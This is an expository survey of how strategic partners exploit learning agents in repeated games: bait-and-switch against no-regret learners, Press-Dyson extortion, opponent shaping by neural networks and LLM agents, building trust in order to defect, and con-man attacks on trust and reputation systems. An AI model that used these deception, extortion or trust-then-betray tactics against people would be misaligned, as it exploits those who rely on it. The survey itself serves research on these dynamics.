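An honest partner does best by announcing that it will take in half the rounds. The agent then has no reason to switch from neutral, and the partner averages 1.5 points a round, or 300 over 200 rounds. If the partner took more often, the agent would guard.

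Suppose instead that the partner baits for 100 rounds and then takes for 100. By the end of the baiting, relying on the partner has a score of 10, staying neutral has 0 and guarding has −100. After ten takes, relying has lost its lead and the agent becomes neutral. It stays neutral for about 90 rounds, because guarding needs 100 takes to catch up. The partner earns 100 points during the baiting, 10 while the agent still relies on it and 270 from the neutral agent, for a total of 380. The agent ends with about 0 points, no worse than if it had stayed neutral or guarded throughout, so its regret is about zero.

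The partner gains because it baits only while the agent relies on it, when each bait earns 1 point. If the partner mixed baits and takes at announced odds, the agent would be neutral and each bait would earn nothing. A learner using multiplicative weights switches gradually, so the figures are approximate for a short game. In a longer game the partner can lengthen both phases, and the bonus grows in proportion.

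The third action matters here. Ahmadi and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that a deception bonus exists in some games where a mean-based learner has more than two actions. (Some stricter learning rules hold every partner to its Stackelberg value.)

A no-regret agent is much better protected in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The partner can exceed the value of the game only at the agent's expense, and some fixed action would have earned the agent at least its minimax value against the same moves. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore conclude that the agent's regret limits the partner's total gain above the value of the game. Matching pennies with the option to sit out is very nearly zero-sum. The partner gains half a point a round in that game because the agent follows the leader, and its average gain would shrink towards zero against a no-regret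 learner.

They also show how the remaining gain depends on how fast the agent learns. While the agent is still abandoning its bad actions, the partner can earn an amount on the scale of 1/η. If the partner keeps changing its own play, it can also profit from the agent's delayed responses, on the scale of η*T*. In a game of *T* = 10,000 rounds with η at 0.01, both quantities are 100, though the actual gains also depend on constants specific to the game. Raising η to 0.1 reduces the first to 10 and increases the second to 1,000, so a faster learner loses less while abandoning bad actions but more to a partner that keeps changing its play.

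### How hard it is to plan the bait

If the agent has a short memory, a partner can calculate the best possible sequence of actions by working through every history the agent might remember. With three actions, there are 243 such histories for a memory of five rounds and about 3.5 billion for a memory of 20. For long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues offer a simpler method that secures at least half of the best possible total payoff, provided the partner's payoffs are never negative. It divides the game into blocks as long as the agent's memory. The partner uses one block to fill that memory with the most exploitable history, exploits it in the next block, then repeats.

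No such short cycle is guaranteed to work against an agent that remembers everything. In one of their games, the agent offers the partner a prize only when the effects of four different actions cancel exactly. The payoffs are prime numbers no larger than 19, yet the partner needs 12,901 rounds to collect the prize once.

Planning against an agent that uses follow the leader is computationally hard in general. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this by building games around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each of the partner's actions sets one value, and the agent opens itself to a huge loss only after a sequence of actions that satisfies every condition. A method that always found a near-optimal bait could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem. No efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible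 total payoff, even in zero-sum games, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Assos and colleagues prove a similar result for multiplicative weights, using a version of the travelling salesman problem. Unless P = NP, every efficient planner falls short of the best total by at least a fixed amount per round in some games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to mean-based learners generally, under a condition on how fast γ shrinks, and show that letting the partner randomise doesn't help. In zero-sum games, by contrast, planning against a no-regret learner is easy. The partner can play its best response to the agent's current probabilities in each round, because no plan could earn it much more than the value of the game.

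The difficulty of finding the best plan gives an agent only weak protection. The hard cases are games in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game, and Assos and colleagues cite efficient methods for games with two actions per player and for agents with small memories. A partner can also gain from any plan that works better than honesty, even if it isn't the best one.

Most of these results assume that the partner knows both the payoffs and the agent's learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues relax the second assumption by giving the partner only a list of possible rules, all with the same memory length *m*. If none of the rules involves chance, the partner can repeatedly play a sequence of moves after which the remaining rules would produce different actions, then eliminate those that don't match what the agent does. This takes at most about *m* rounds for each rule on the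 list.

If the agent's rule randomises, the partner prepares the best bait for each candidate rule and learns over repeated rounds which bait yields the most reward. The partner's expected total reward is at least half of the best possible, minus an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. This guarantee relies on the partner having a blank action, worth nothing to either player, that it can use to clear the agent's memory, and few real interactions offer such an action.

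### Which games and learners are exposed

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against follow the leader in random games, because the games above were chosen to make a point and don't show how often deception pays. They ran 500 trials for each setting, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The average bonus was consistently low when the players' payoffs were independent, and much larger in zero-sum games. In zero-sum games it rose with the number of actions, probably because a partner with more actions is more likely to have a very profitable reply to whatever the agent does. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent in a zero-sum game can avoid these losses by playing its minimax strategy instead of predicting its partner.

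A bait-and-switch can beat honesty only if the agent's best reply depends on what it predicts and its response earns the partner more than any open commitment could. The stag hunt meets only the first condition, because a partner who openly commits to hunting stag already gets 4 points a round, the most the game offers.

The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because a follow-the-leader agent always defects in it. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with the same structure. The partner would earn 10 points if the agent chose one of its two actions, but the agent always does better with the other, so the partner never gets more than 1 point a round and the deception bonus is zero.

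Other learners can be baited in the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest Q-learner estimates what each of its actions earns and usually plays the one with the higher estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it played a small step towards the payoff it received. It leaves the other estimate unchanged, even if that estimate is out of date.

Suppose such an agent last defected when its partner also defected, so it values defection at 1 point. If the partner now cooperates in 40 per cent of rounds, the agent's estimate for cooperating stays at around 1.2, so it keeps cooperating. It averages 1.2 points a round, while its partner averages 4.2. The agent would average 2.6 by defecting against the same moves, but it can discover this only by defecting in a round when the partner happens to cooperate.

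*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) tests how much a partner can gain this way. Two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other came to cooperate 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced one of them with a strategic player, cooperation fell to 60 per cent, because the strategic player defected while getting the Q-learner to cooperate. The strategic player's score, which gives more weight to earlier rounds, almost doubled from 0.1041 to 0.2051. In a random zero-sum game with four actions, its score rose from 0.4465 to 0.5340.

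This strategic player knew the payoffs and the exact learning rule, and it saw every action, so it could reconstruct the Q-learner's estimates after each round and plan how to change them. Arslantas and colleagues intend its results as a benchmark for manipulators with less information, who would presumably gain less.

The same kind of steering can also benefit the learners. When a strategic player had the same goals as two Q-learners, the average score of all three rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396, whereas a strategic player with opposing goals gained at the learners' expense.

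## Extortion: steering a partner that adapts faster

A bait-and-switch works only while the agent expects something that won't happen. In extortion, the partner plays one consistent strategy under which an adapting agent earns most by cooperating, while the partner takes the larger share of the gains. An agent that knew this strategy exactly before the first round would still do best by cooperating, so the extortioner's profit, unlike the deception bonus, doesn't depend on misleading the agent.

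Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how simple such a strategy can be. The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. In one of their examples, the probability is 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the agent did, and zero after both defected. These probabilities guarantee that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the agent's, whatever the agent does.

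### Why the ratio holds

Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because their proof sets the determinant of a matrix to zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a simpler proof that follows the extortioner's moves from one round to the next.

A cooperative move counts as 1 and a defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the extortioner's move drops from 1 to an average of 11/13, a change of −4/26. The table gives this average change for each outcome, along with each player's surplus, which is its score minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

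| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Agent's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × agent's | Expected change in extortioner's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 |
| Only extortioner cooperates | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 |
| Only agent cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column equals the one before it divided by 26. Over a whole game, the changes add up to the difference between the extortioner's final move and its first, which is between −1 and 1. After *N* rounds, the expected average of the fourth column is therefore within 26/*N* of zero, or 0.26 points after 100 rounds and 0.026 after 1,000. In the long run, the extortioner's average surplus must be three times the agent's.

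This argument holds however the agent chooses its moves. Even if the agent remembers the whole game or changes its strategy every round, it can change the size of the two surpluses but not their ratio.

If the agent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The agent then earns 21/11, or about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner earns 41/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73. No other strategy earns the agent more against this partner.

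The same construction works for any ratio χ, which Press and Dyson call the extortion factor. If the agent always cooperates, the extortioner earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the agent earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, the extortioner's score approaches 4.33 and the agent's falls towards 1, at which point the agent no longer has a reason to cooperate. When χ is 1, both earn 3, and tit for tat is one of the strategies in this fair case.

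### How an adapting agent gives in

Suppose both players have been defecting and the agent cooperates once before going back to defection. It gets 0 points in that round instead of 1. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26, and if it does, it keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round. The agent gains 4 extra points in each of those rounds, for an expected 2.15 points. After subtracting the point it lost, the agent gains 1.15 points on average, while the extortioner gains 3.46. An agent that notices this will try cooperating more often.

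Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 playing against an agent that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score. In all ten runs they show, the agent ended up with about 1.59 points and the extortioner with 3.94, the most each could get.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) proves that an agent facing an extortionate strategy will end up cooperating in every round if each change it makes raises its score, whatever strategy it starts with. The proof covers games that may end after any round. It requires the players' combined score to be higher when only one defects than when both do, as it is here (5 against 2). With these payoffs, an extortionate strategy can exist only if the chance of another round is more than one half, and an extortion factor of 3 requires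 a chance of at least 9/13.

An extortioner facing a reciprocator such as tit for tat ends up in mutual defection. Tit for tat's long-run average payoff equals its partner's, so their surpluses are equal, and equal surpluses can be in a ratio of three to one only if both are zero. Two extortioners facing each other also end up in mutual defection.

An agent that understands what its partner is doing can refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Refusing may persuade a partner who is paying attention to offer a better split. But if the partner has fixed its strategy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing only loses the agent points.

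A partner can also steer an agent towards behaviour other than cooperation. Press and Dyson describe related strategies that fix the agent's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the agent does. For example, cooperating with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes in the table holds that average at 2. A partner could move slowly between such strategies to reward any pattern it chose in the agent's last 1,000 moves. An agent that adapted only to raise its score would learn that pattern.

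### The slower side leads

Once the agent cooperates in every round, the extortioner could earn 5 points a round by always defecting, compared with 3.73 by keeping to its strategy. But the agent would then learn to defect again, and both would fall back to 1 point a round. Extortion therefore favours a partner that changes slowly compared with the agent.

Hilbe and colleagues tested this in simulations of two evolving populations, hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But the hosts then evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

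Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, explain the result with simple arithmetic. Suppose that either side loses 1 point by helping fully and the other gains 4. If both help fully, each earns 3. Now suppose the host returns a fixed fraction *r* of whatever help it receives. A symbiont that helps fully earns 4*r* − 1, so it benefits from helping if *r* is above one quarter. The host therefore does best by returning just over a quarter. Such a host, which Frean and Abraham call a miser, earns almost 3.75 points, while the symbiont earns barely more than zero.

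Another simulation had 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, and the symbionts evolved for 25 generations each time a host was replaced. After about 20 host generations, or 2,000 replacements, the symbionts' average payoff was less than a tenth of the hosts'. Hosts gained this advantage only when they responded to each symbiont individually. When they responded to their symbionts' average behaviour, a symbiont could avoid the burden of helping and lose little, and cooperation collapsed.

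The symbionts in this model couldn't leave. Frean and Abraham compare them to employees, who may put up with poor conditions if changing jobs is risky but can limit how badly an employer treats them. Frean and Abraham also expect real misers to attract or support fewer symbionts, which would make such an extreme split less profitable.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found more generally that the slower-evolving species in a mutually beneficial relationship is likely to get the larger share. They named the effect in contrast to the Red Queen theory, which holds that coevolution favours fast evolution. In a book chapter with the same main title, they explain that slow evolution limits a species' ability to change its behaviour, which lets it commit to threats. Damore and Gore, in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, show that if symbionts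 evolve much faster than their host, the outcome is the same as in a game where the host leads by moving first and the symbionts respond.

A leader doesn't always need a conditional strategy like the extortioner's. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses either to swerve (cooperate) or to drive straight on. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) uses these payoffs, with the agent's points first.

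| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Littman and Stone's Bully strategy defects in every round. A learning agent facing it learns to cooperate, because cooperating earns 1.5 points and defecting earns 1. They played Bully against two kinds of Q-learner for 30,000 rounds, and it averaged about 3.37 points over the last 5,000. It would have averaged 3.5 if the learners hadn't chosen a random move in a tenth of the rounds. Bully does best by appearing unable to learn, but if two players try this, both defect in every round and get 1 point each.

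In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully gains almost nothing, because an agent's best reply to constant defection is to defect. To do better, the partner has to reward cooperation, and the agent has to be able to connect the reward with what it did, so an agent can be too simple to extort. Littman and Stone's other leading strategy, Godfather, amounts to tit for tat in this game. It averaged 2.95 points against a Q-learner that remembered its own previous action, but only 1.38 against one that didn't, because that learner couldn't tell which of its actions had earned the reward or punishment.

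Moving slowly becomes a disadvantage in games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, a player that changes slowly gives its opponent time to learn its strategy and beat it. Damore and Gore find that slow evolution helps a host in mutually beneficial relationships but hurts it in antagonistic ones.

Even in relationships that benefit both sides, the slower side doesn't always have the advantage. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage either way. In a model from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, the slower species has the advantage when the two sides meet in pairs, but the faster one does in groups of five.

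Slowness also helps a player only if the strategy it is slow to abandon is a good one to commit to. The slow no-regret learners in the previous section lost out because their strategies were not designed to secure a larger share. They were still best-responding, but to old evidence.

### Learning to shape another learner

In what computer scientists call opponent shaping, a learning agent considers how its moves will change what another learner does. In an early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), each agent predicts the other's next learning step and adjusts its strategy to influence that step. The prediction relies on an assumption about how the other agent learns, which will be wrong if that agent is also trying to shape its opponent. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) instead treats many of the opponent's learning steps as one long game and learns by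 trial and error what earns reward over the whole game, but it needs one player to learn slowly while the other learns fast.

Weis and colleagues, whose experiments with in-context learners were described earlier, asked whether shaping would arise without either device. Because these networks learn quickly within a game and slowly across games, each can learn over many games to exploit the others' fast adaptation, while the others can learn to exploit its own.

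The experiments used two training methods. In the first, a network learned to predict how games unfold, then chose its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. Its training started with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies. The second was a standard trial-and-error method called advantage actor-critic (A2C), which started without any recorded games. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and its victim lost 1.

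In the test described earlier, the network that learned to exploit a frozen opponent used extortion, getting that opponent to cooperate on unfair terms.

How much the extortioner gained depended on the training method. The predictive network earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than mutual cooperation would have given it but more than its victim earned. The A2C network earned about 1.25 against a frozen network of its own kind. For comparison, a zero-determinant extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 would earn 1.29 from a fully cooperative agent at these payoffs. Weis and colleagues note that the A2C network's play was irregular and looked more like a complicated attack on a particular opponent than regular extortion.

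Next, they took two networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Extortioners with fixed strategies would have ended up in mutual defection, but these networks still adapted to each other within a game, so each pressured the other into cooperating more. Training reinforced this, and the two predictive networks came to cooperate. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

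In the main experiment, networks learned all of this together by playing both other learners and random fixed strategies. Both training methods led to cooperation between learners. Partway through training, the networks tried to extort each other at the start of a game, then became more cooperative as it went on. Against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit for tat, they mostly defected.

Two variations on the experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers gave each network, at the start of the game, either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so each network trained only with another learner. For the predictive network, they also replaced the preparatory games with random moves.

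Weis and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to cooperate because they had to infer their opponents' strategies during play. Facing many unknown strategies made them responsive, which let other learners gain by influencing them. When a network knew from the start that it was facing a learner, it could defect against learners without adapting any less to fixed strategies. This fits their explanation, although the second variation is weaker evidence because it removed both the variety of opponents and, for the predictive network, the useful preparation.

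These results complicate the case against quick adaptation. An agent that no partner can influence won't be extorted, but it also gives a self-interested partner no reason to cooperate. The frozen network did badly because it responded to its partner within each game but could never learn to resist or push back. Two networks that could each shape the other did much better. Being easy to influence seems dangerous mainly when the partner keeps learning from game to game and the agent does not.

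Weis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in large language models, which also adapt in context and learn from varied behaviour. Their own networks were tiny by comparison and played only the prisoner's dilemma. Other researchers have begun to study shaping with language models. Segura, Hailes and Musolesi's *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a method from the same family as M-FOS. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), by Piche and colleagues, follows LOLA in modelling the other player's learning step.

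### Refusing to bend

An agent can use the extortioner's own method against it by fixing a strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner playing against it earns less as the extortion factor rises. An extortioner that wants to maximise its own score then does best to lower the factor to 1, which is the fair split.

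*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) includes one example in its simulations, a strategy called PSO Gambler that was found by machine learning. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after it defects and its partner cooperates. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after its partner has exploited it and 0.12 after mutual defection. The table compares it with an agent that always cooperates, using average points per round calculated from these probabilities.

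| Extortion factor | Extortioner against full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extortioner against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.17 |

An extortionate partner scores more against the full cooperator by raising its extortion factor, but against PSO Gambler, a partner with a factor of 3 could raise its score from 1.91 to 3 by becoming fair. Most of that improvement comes when the partner is already close to fair. Lowering the factor from 5 to 3 gains it only 0.05 points a round, which it could easily miss if it is learning from noisy results.

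Chen and Fu also study partners that can choose any probabilities of cooperating after the agent's last cooperation or defection. They use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. For one class of unbending strategies, they prove that the partner always does best by fully reciprocating cooperation if *b* is at least 1.62 times *c*. Below that ratio, constant defection can be the partner's best reply to some of these strategies.

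Even when full reciprocity is best, a partner that learns by small steps may not reach it. In one of Chen and Fu's examples, if *b* is three times *c* and the partner never cooperates after a defection, its score falls as it begins to reciprocate. The score starts to rise only once the partner reciprocates more than one in five cooperative moves.

Whether a strategy is unbending can also depend on the payoffs. Chen and Fu list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending. It repeats its last action after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. With the payoffs used here, an extortioner with a factor of 2 earns 2.25 points a round against it, and one with a factor of 3 earns 2.36. An extortioner that adjusts its factor gradually would therefore become greedier.

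Chen and colleagues placed PSO Gambler on a grid with extortioners and unconditional cooperators, where successful players' strategies spread to neighbouring squares. With an extortion factor of 4, PSO Gambler became the most common strategy, and extortioners fell below a third of the population. Extortioners did not become dominant at any extortion factor.

Refusing to bend is expensive if the partner doesn't learn. Against an extortioner permanently fixed at a factor of 3, PSO Gambler earns 0.61 points a round less than it would by giving in. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 0.80 instead of the 1 point it could guarantee itself. If the extortioner held out for 100 rounds and then became fair, the agent would need about 56 rounds of mutual cooperation to make up what it had lost by refusing. (The learning algorithm LAFF also accepts a cost of this kind, punishing partners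 that try to bully it.)

An agent deciding whether to hold out therefore has to judge how fast its partner learns and how long the two will keep playing. A stubborn partner has an incentive to look as if it will never change, even if it eventually would.

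## Building trust in order to defect

Some partners are reliable for a long time and cheat only once the agent has come to depend on them, unlike an extortioner, which treats the agent the same way throughout. Such a partner provides real benefits and gains a reputation for reliability. It then profits from one betrayal large enough to recover everything it gave, or from many smaller ones, repairing trust in between. In a bait-and-switch, the partner instead shapes the agent's prediction of its next move, and its baits may be worth nothing to the agent.

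The agent can't observe whether the partner planned to defect. A supplier that ships bad parts after a year of good ones may have intended to from the start, or it may have run into debt last week. The earlier deliveries look the same in both cases. Even a partner that sincerely meant to cooperate can defect if the game becomes likely to end soon, since it then has less to lose.

### When an enemy tells the truth

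Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives it doesn't know. The partner may be a friend, who wants the same outcome as the agent, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The agent can judge only by what the partner does, so an enemy can earn its trust by giving accurate and valuable information, then exploit that trust by lying when the stakes are high enough.

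A simplified version with invented numbers shows when that is. In each round, the agent chooses between two options, and only the partner knows which is right. The agent gains the stake if it chooses correctly and loses it otherwise, and an enemy's score is the reverse. Without advice, the agent has to guess, so both players average zero. If the agent follows an enemy's advice, the enemy loses the stake by telling the truth and gains it by lying, but after a lie the agent never listens to it again.

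| Round | Stake | Enemy's loss from telling the truth until then | Enemy's total if it lies in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 27 | 13 | **14** |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

The enemy should tell the truth for three rounds and lie in the fourth. In general, it should lie in round *t* if, for every later round *T*,

stake in round *t* ≥ stake in round *T* − sum of the stakes from round *t* to round *T* − 1

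The right-hand side is what the enemy would earn from now on by staying truthful until round *T* and then lying. Waiting just one more round is better than lying now only if the next stake is more than twice the current one. If the game might end before then, the stakes have to grow faster. With a 0.6 chance of another round, the next stake must be more than 3.3 times the current one. The stakes in the table never grow that fast, so the enemy would lie in the first round.

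An agent that knew the enemy's plan might still follow the advice in round 4. If 60 per cent of partners are friends, following it earns an average of 0.6 × 27 − 0.4 × 27 = 5.4 points. If only 40 per cent are friends, the average is −5.4, and the agent should ignore the advice unless the earlier rounds have made it more confident that its partner is a friend. It learns nothing from those rounds if every enemy tells the truth in them. But if a third of the enemies had already lied, 40 friends and 40 enemies out of every 100 partners would still have a clean record, and following their advice would break even.

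Sobel also uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. In this example, even an enemy gives the agent good advice worth 13 points before taking 27. If the stakes had stopped at 9, the enemy would have lied in round 3, and the agent would have lost 5 points overall instead of 14. Limiting such losses is one reason to start with small stakes.

### Cheating once and repairing the damage

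In the advice game, one lie destroys the enemy's credibility for good. More forgiving agents give a partner the chance to cheat again. Salehi-Abari and White introduced the con-man attack in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. In this attack, the partner cooperates a fixed number of times, defects once and then repeats the cycle.

They illustrate it with a baker who orders 50 kilograms of flour a day. After ten good deliveries she doubles her order, and the miller sends her 100 kilograms of poor flour at the usual price. She goes back to 50 kilograms, he goes back to good flour, and ten days later he does it again. One delivery in 11 is bad, but the bad deliveries make up a sixth of the flour she buys.

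Salehi-Abari and White tested the attack on three published methods for scoring how far to trust a partner, from −1 to 1. Regret averages the partner's past ratings and gives later ones more weight. FIRE does the same but reduces the weight of old ratings faster. A method by Yu and Singh raises the score a little after each cooperation and lowers it a lot after each defection. The table shows the scores that con-men maintained against Regret and FIRE over 400 rounds.

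| Cooperations before each betrayal | Score under Regret | Lowest score under FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Yu and Singh's method did better against short cycles, but con-men who cooperated 20 or more times before each betrayal still ended up trusted, even though the settings were cautious and counted each defection ten times as much as a cooperation.

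These scores measure only what the agents believed. The simulated agents played tit for tat regardless of the score, so in the prisoner's dilemma used here, each betrayal would lose the con-man a point. The con-man would gain if the agent kept cooperating while the score was high, but defecting in every eleventh round would average only 3.18 points per round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. To gain much more, the con-man would have to save its betrayals for the rounds with the most at stake, as the miller does.

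In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White gave the con-man a better plan, which is to defect whenever its score reaches a target. They then worked out how many cooperations it needs to repair each betrayal. Under Yu and Singh's method, the answer is

ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α)

where α is the weight of a cooperation and β, a negative number, is the weight of a defection. With the cautious settings, α is 0.05 and β is −0.5. When trust is high, a defection doubles the gap between the score and 1, and each cooperation then closes the gap by 5 per cent. A con-man with a score of 0.8 falls to 0.6 when it defects and is back above 0.8 after 14 cooperations. It needs the same 14 the next time, and the time after that, because the method keeps no separate count of betrayals.

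In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White prove that Regret has a similar weakness. To get back to a score of *T*, a con-man never needs more than (1 + *T*)/(1 − *T*) cooperations, which is nine for a score of 0.8 and 39 for 0.95. They also analyse methods that estimate the probability that a partner will cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 1. With these methods, the con-man needs *T*/(1 − *T*) cooperations, or nine for a score of 0.9. The two nines correspond to the same behaviour, since a partner who cooperates nine times in ten has an average rating of 0.8 on Regret's scale.

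Both scores are accurate, because the con-man does cooperate nine times in ten. But an agent is mistaken if it assumes the defections will come at random, since the partner can choose to defect when it is most profitable. A con-man can exploit these two kinds of method without knowing their settings, but against FIRE or Yu and Singh's method it needs the settings to calculate the shortest cycle that works.

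Changing FIRE's memory makes little difference. For a target of 0.8, the con-man needs five cooperations per betrayal when ratings fade quickly and eight when they fade eight times more slowly. With quick fading, a betrayal causes a larger drop in trust, but the agent also forgets it sooner. (Salehi-Abari and White's remedy is to make trust harder to rebuild after each betrayal.)

### Fraud in a simulated marketplace

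A seller with many buyers can build its reputation with some and cheat others. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a cheating strategy. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and an honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A seller that cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price, and the buyer found out 14 days later.

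In one strategy, sellers delivered cheap goods honestly and cheated on expensive ones. An honest seller makes $2.50 on a $10 item and $50 on a $200 item, while a cheat who fails to deliver the $200 item makes $200. If a reputation system counts every sale equally, a few honest sales of cheap items can make up for the damage to the cheat's rating.

In another strategy, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, then abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. The cheating was almost over before the first complaints came in. A third group never delivered anything and kept changing accounts.

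Kerr and Cohen tried these strategies against five systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The Beta system pools all buyers' reports. Under TRAVOS and a later method by Yu and Singh, buyers rely on their own experience when they have enough of it and otherwise ask others. Under Basic Trunits, sellers must put up units of trust in proportion to the price of each sale, which they lose if they cheat. The table shows the cheats' profits in the second half of a 1,000-day simulation, as a percentage of what honest sellers earned.

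| System | Honest on cheap goods only | Honest for 45 days, then 15 of fraud | Never honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 146 | 139 | 5,573 |
| Beta | 126 | 59 | 229 |
| TRAVOS | 225 | 74 | 310 |
| Yu and Singh | 200 | 270 | 263 |
| Basic Trunits | 35 | 101 | 292 |

Cheating only on expensive goods beat honesty under every system except Basic Trunits, where a seller loses more trust by cheating on an expensive item than it gains by selling a cheap one honestly. TRAVOS did worse than Beta even though both estimate honesty similarly. Kerr and Cohen suggest that TRAVOS buyers who had enough experience with a seller ignored warnings from others, so each buyer lost trust only after being cheated directly.

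The 45-day plan was less reliable. It failed under Beta and TRAVOS because buyers soon found sellers they could trust and preferred them to new accounts. Under four of the five systems, sellers who never delivered anything did better than those who followed the plan, and under the fifth they did about equally well. A cheat who can change identities freely has little reason to spend 45 days building a good reputation. But part of the non-delivering sellers' advantage may have come from being able to advertise every product in the market, including ones they couldn't supply, which brought in more sales and kept buyers from finding honest sellers.

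Cheats who didn't know which system they were facing could run several strategies at once from separate accounts, which earned them between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers. Kerr and Cohen did not try to optimise the details of each strategy, so a careful cheat might do better. However, two thirds of the sellers in this market were cheats of some kind, which made honest ones unusually hard to find.

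Buyers who rely on other people's ratings can also fall for an adviser who builds trust by rating honestly and then starts to lie. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, found that this is far from the most harmful strategy. They measured harm by how little a user can learn from the ratings. Suppose a quarter of advisers are honest and each adviser gives two yes-or-no ratings, which could convey at most two bits. If the dishonest advisers tell the truth once and then lie, a user who can check each rating afterwards still gets about 1.19 bits. The user gets the same amount if the dishonest advisers always lie, because consistent lies are easy to interpret.

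The most harmful advisers are less predictable. They tell the truth in the first rating with probability one third. Those who told the truth then lie in the second, while those who lied are equally likely to lie or tell the truth. A user who doesn't know which kind of adviser it has can't learn anything from either rating. This result assumes that all ratings matter equally, so it doesn't cover an adviser who saves a single lie for the most valuable decision.

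### Cheating before leaving

A seller who is about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation and can cheat as much as buyers allow. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and consider it extremely difficult to combat. Even Basic Trunits is vulnerable to it, because losing the right to make future sales doesn't deter a seller who doesn't want to make any.

Sales records can show whether complaints rise before sellers leave, but not why. Some sellers may have planned the fraud when they opened their accounts, while others may have decided to quit for unrelated reasons and stopped taking care. Complaints may also drive sellers out, as when a seller runs out of money, fails to deliver, gets bad ratings and can no longer find buyers. Complaint counts would look similar in all these cases.

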